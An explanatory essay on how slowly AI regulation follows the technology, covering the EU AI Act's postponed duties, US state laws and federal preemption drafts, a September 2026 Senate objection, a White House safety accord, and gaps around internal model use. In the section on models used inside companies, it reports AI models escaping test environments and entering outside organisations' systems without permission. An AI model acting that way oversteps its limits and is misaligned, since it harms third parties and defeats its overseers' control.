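| 2026 | Amendments postpone the "high-risk" duties | Claude Fable 5 |
| December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply | |
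| August 2028 | AI built into regulated products must comply | |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. That scheme suits software with one purpose, but the model behind ChatGPT can both screen applicants and write poems. Lawmakers therefore spent much of 2023 working out separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they trained these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. The 2024 text let the Commission fine these developers only from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

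### Why the EU postponed its own rules

A company can show that it meets the act's duties for high-risk systems by following an official technical standard. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Several governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled out a pause that month, then proposed one in November. The 2026 amendments delayed the start of the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI built into products such as medical devices.

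The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. That was probably wise, because company representatives sit on the committees that write the standards, and tying the start date to the standards would have let some companies postpone their own duties by working slowly.

More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital changes that included the postponement. The act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties start, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. The postponement therefore delays protection for job applicants, and software first sold during the extra 16 months may never have to comply. It also gives sellers a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

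During the first delay, from 2021 to 2024, lawmakers saw what general-purpose models could do and rewrote the act to cover them. The delay since then has mostly been a wait for committees to finish. This wait produces no evidence, though companies will have clearer instructions when it ends.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

In the United States, states passed laws on frontier models before Congress did. California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have required precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious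 incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. None of these three laws requires state approval before a release.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a shorter version in a draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on using them. Trahan's office said in a document that the federal government could better run the safety standards in the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that state attorneys general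 could still enforce them.

Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The three-year override of state laws would delay the states, which have made rules faster than the federal government, while companies kept developing models. But the draft would also give developers duties that no federal law now contains, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Whether the trade is good depends on how well Congress would keep those duties up to date during the three years.

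A Senate draft from September took a different approach that would restrict both the states and AI developers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block dangerous models.

### 29 September 2026

By mid-September, heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it. Two events on 29 September showed how Washington would respond.

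*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security.

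Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which ended the attempt without a recorded vote. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said federal standards must also address the patchwork of state laws. He also said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint about haste had some force, since the bill did not have a number yet.

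But only Congress had to wait, because companies could still release models while senators negotiated. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election.

A veto point helps preserve existing law. American law mostly allows developers to release AI models without prior approval, so the objection protected their ability to release models quickly. If the law had required approval, the same objection could have stopped a bill to weaken that requirement.

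One senator can block only the shortcut. The ordinary route usually requires 60 votes to end debate, along with the support of a committee, the House and the president. If each of these four gatekeepers independently let through 70% of the bills that reached it, about 24% of bills would become law. In practice the gatekeepers often agree, which improves the odds for some bills and worsens them for others. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that day that lawmakers would "further deliberate", and did not commit to a bill.

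Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that many members of the newly elected Congress want strict AI rules but would have to get them past a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono sees this disagreement as an opening for modest legislation.

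The other event was at the White House, where Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) put their names to an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that it asks of companies:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
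2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers sets a waiting period or lets an outsider stop a release, so a company could comply fully and never delay a model. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

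Basu also describes a *New York Times* report from the same afternoon, which said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the first two layers are weak on their own, because they produce warnings that the same executives can ignore. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but its members also answer to shareholders. Democratic senator Brian Schatz raised this concern on the Senate floor, doubting that companies heading for enormous stock-market listings would put safety first. OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to share some of the worry, saying the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

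### Models already at work inside the company

Rules that apply at release leave a gap because a company can use a model internally before selling it. Staff may spend months using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Suppose a company does this for the six months before release and gives a federal board access 45 days beforehand, as Warner's bill would require. The company will have used the model for about four and a half months before the board sees it. If the main worry is AI speeding up AI research, much of the effect will already have happened.

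AI models can also harm outsiders before release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission after getting onto the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Because these incidents happened during testing, a check made only at release would come too late to prevent them.

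| Measure | What a developer must do before release | Internal use | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and, for the most capable, assess its dangers | Research and testing before a model goes on the market are exempt | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety report | Regular summaries of the risks go to a state office | $1 million per violation |
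| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Publish a safety framework | The framework must cover it, including models that evade oversight | $1 million a day |
| June 2026 executive order | Offer the government access 30 days ahead (voluntary) | Staff access reportedly limited during the review | None |
| White House accord | Set up four layers of checks | Controls apply during training too | None |

The federal review is the only measure in the table that might restrict internal use directly. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the 30-day access period. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log all access during the review, and employees would have limited use of them. This would close part of the gap for the last month of internal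 use. The limits would also keep a company's safety researchers away from the model unless the rules exempted them.

The details are uncertain because the administration, according to the Center for American Progress, declined to publish the framework it finished in early August. Fortune found that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Secrecy removes one of the main benefits of delay, because outsiders cannot object to a rule they have not read.

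A law could cover internal use by starting its requirements when training ends or when a model passes a capability test, instead of at release. That would be harder to enforce because releases are public, while an agency would learn that a company had begun using a model internally only from the company, a whistleblower or an inspector with access to its systems.

### The case for having waited

Amodei defends the decision not to regulate AI heavily in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would therefore probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important dangers. He draws on the company's voluntary safety policy, in which a fixed list of requirements could easily lead staff to spend most of their compliance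 effort (he uses 95% as an illustration) on things that matter little, while the biggest risks were not on the list. A statute with the same flaw would be much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

The EU's experience partly supports him. If Parliament had passed the 2021 proposal unchanged, the act would have had no chapter for the models that now matter most. Because lawmakers took three years, they could add one before the act became law, which was easier than amending it afterwards.

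Anthropic argued at the time for transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety tests and report incidents so that lawmakers can later target risks that have become clear. Waiting makes sense under such laws because they produce evidence in the meantime. But this justifies only the kind of waiting that California did. Congress passed neither a testing law nor a transparency law, so it gave up the protection of the first without requiring the disclosures that might have improved the next law.

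Ignorance also doesn't explain every delay. The EU's postponed duties concern hiring, credit and exams, where people understood the danger of unfair automated decisions well before 2021. Amodei also has an interest in the argument, since his company would have borne the cost of early rules. He now wants binding rules and worries that the first federal steps are at least a year behind the technology.

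### Measuring the lag

Amodei's "at least a year" is a judgment, and it is hard to be more precise because the length of a lag depends on when the count starts. The table gives the number of months from three possible starting points to the first binding duties on frontier developers.

| Clock starts with | EU duties for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
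| GPT-3, June 2020 | 62 months late | 67 months late | None after 78 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 32 months late | 37 months late | None after 48 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months early | 3 months early | None after 8 months |

If regulation was already needed when GPT-3 came out, Europe lagged by more than five years. Amodei treats Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become a matter of national security, and if the need for rules dates from that model, the EU and California were early. The US federal government is late by either measure.

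A short lag isn't necessarily good. If the EU had hurried its 2021 text into law, the lag would have been short, but the law would have barely covered chatbots. It would be better to measure when a rule first changed what a company did, though outsiders can seldom observe that. For example, SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and a company that publishes the required report may have changed nothing else.

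Much of the writing on governance lag is conceptual. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* calls the gap structural, which is a claim about the nature of legal institutions, not an estimate of how far they lag. Caputo makes a legal argument that extra checks make agencies rigid without giving the public control. Agencies have made too few binding AI rules to test this directly, and the nearest evidence comes from other fields, such as the Federal Trade Commission's five years of work on a rule about cancelling subscriptions.

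Cruz's request for independent judges is the kind of check Caputo has in mind. Judges could slow an AI safety board and give companies more chances to fight its decisions. They might also have made the Commerce Department explain the danger behind its order against Claude Fable 5, which it sent to Anthropic without details. A legislature could keep some speed and some accountability by letting the board block a release immediately and giving the company a quick hearing afterwards, with the model off the market until the judge decides.
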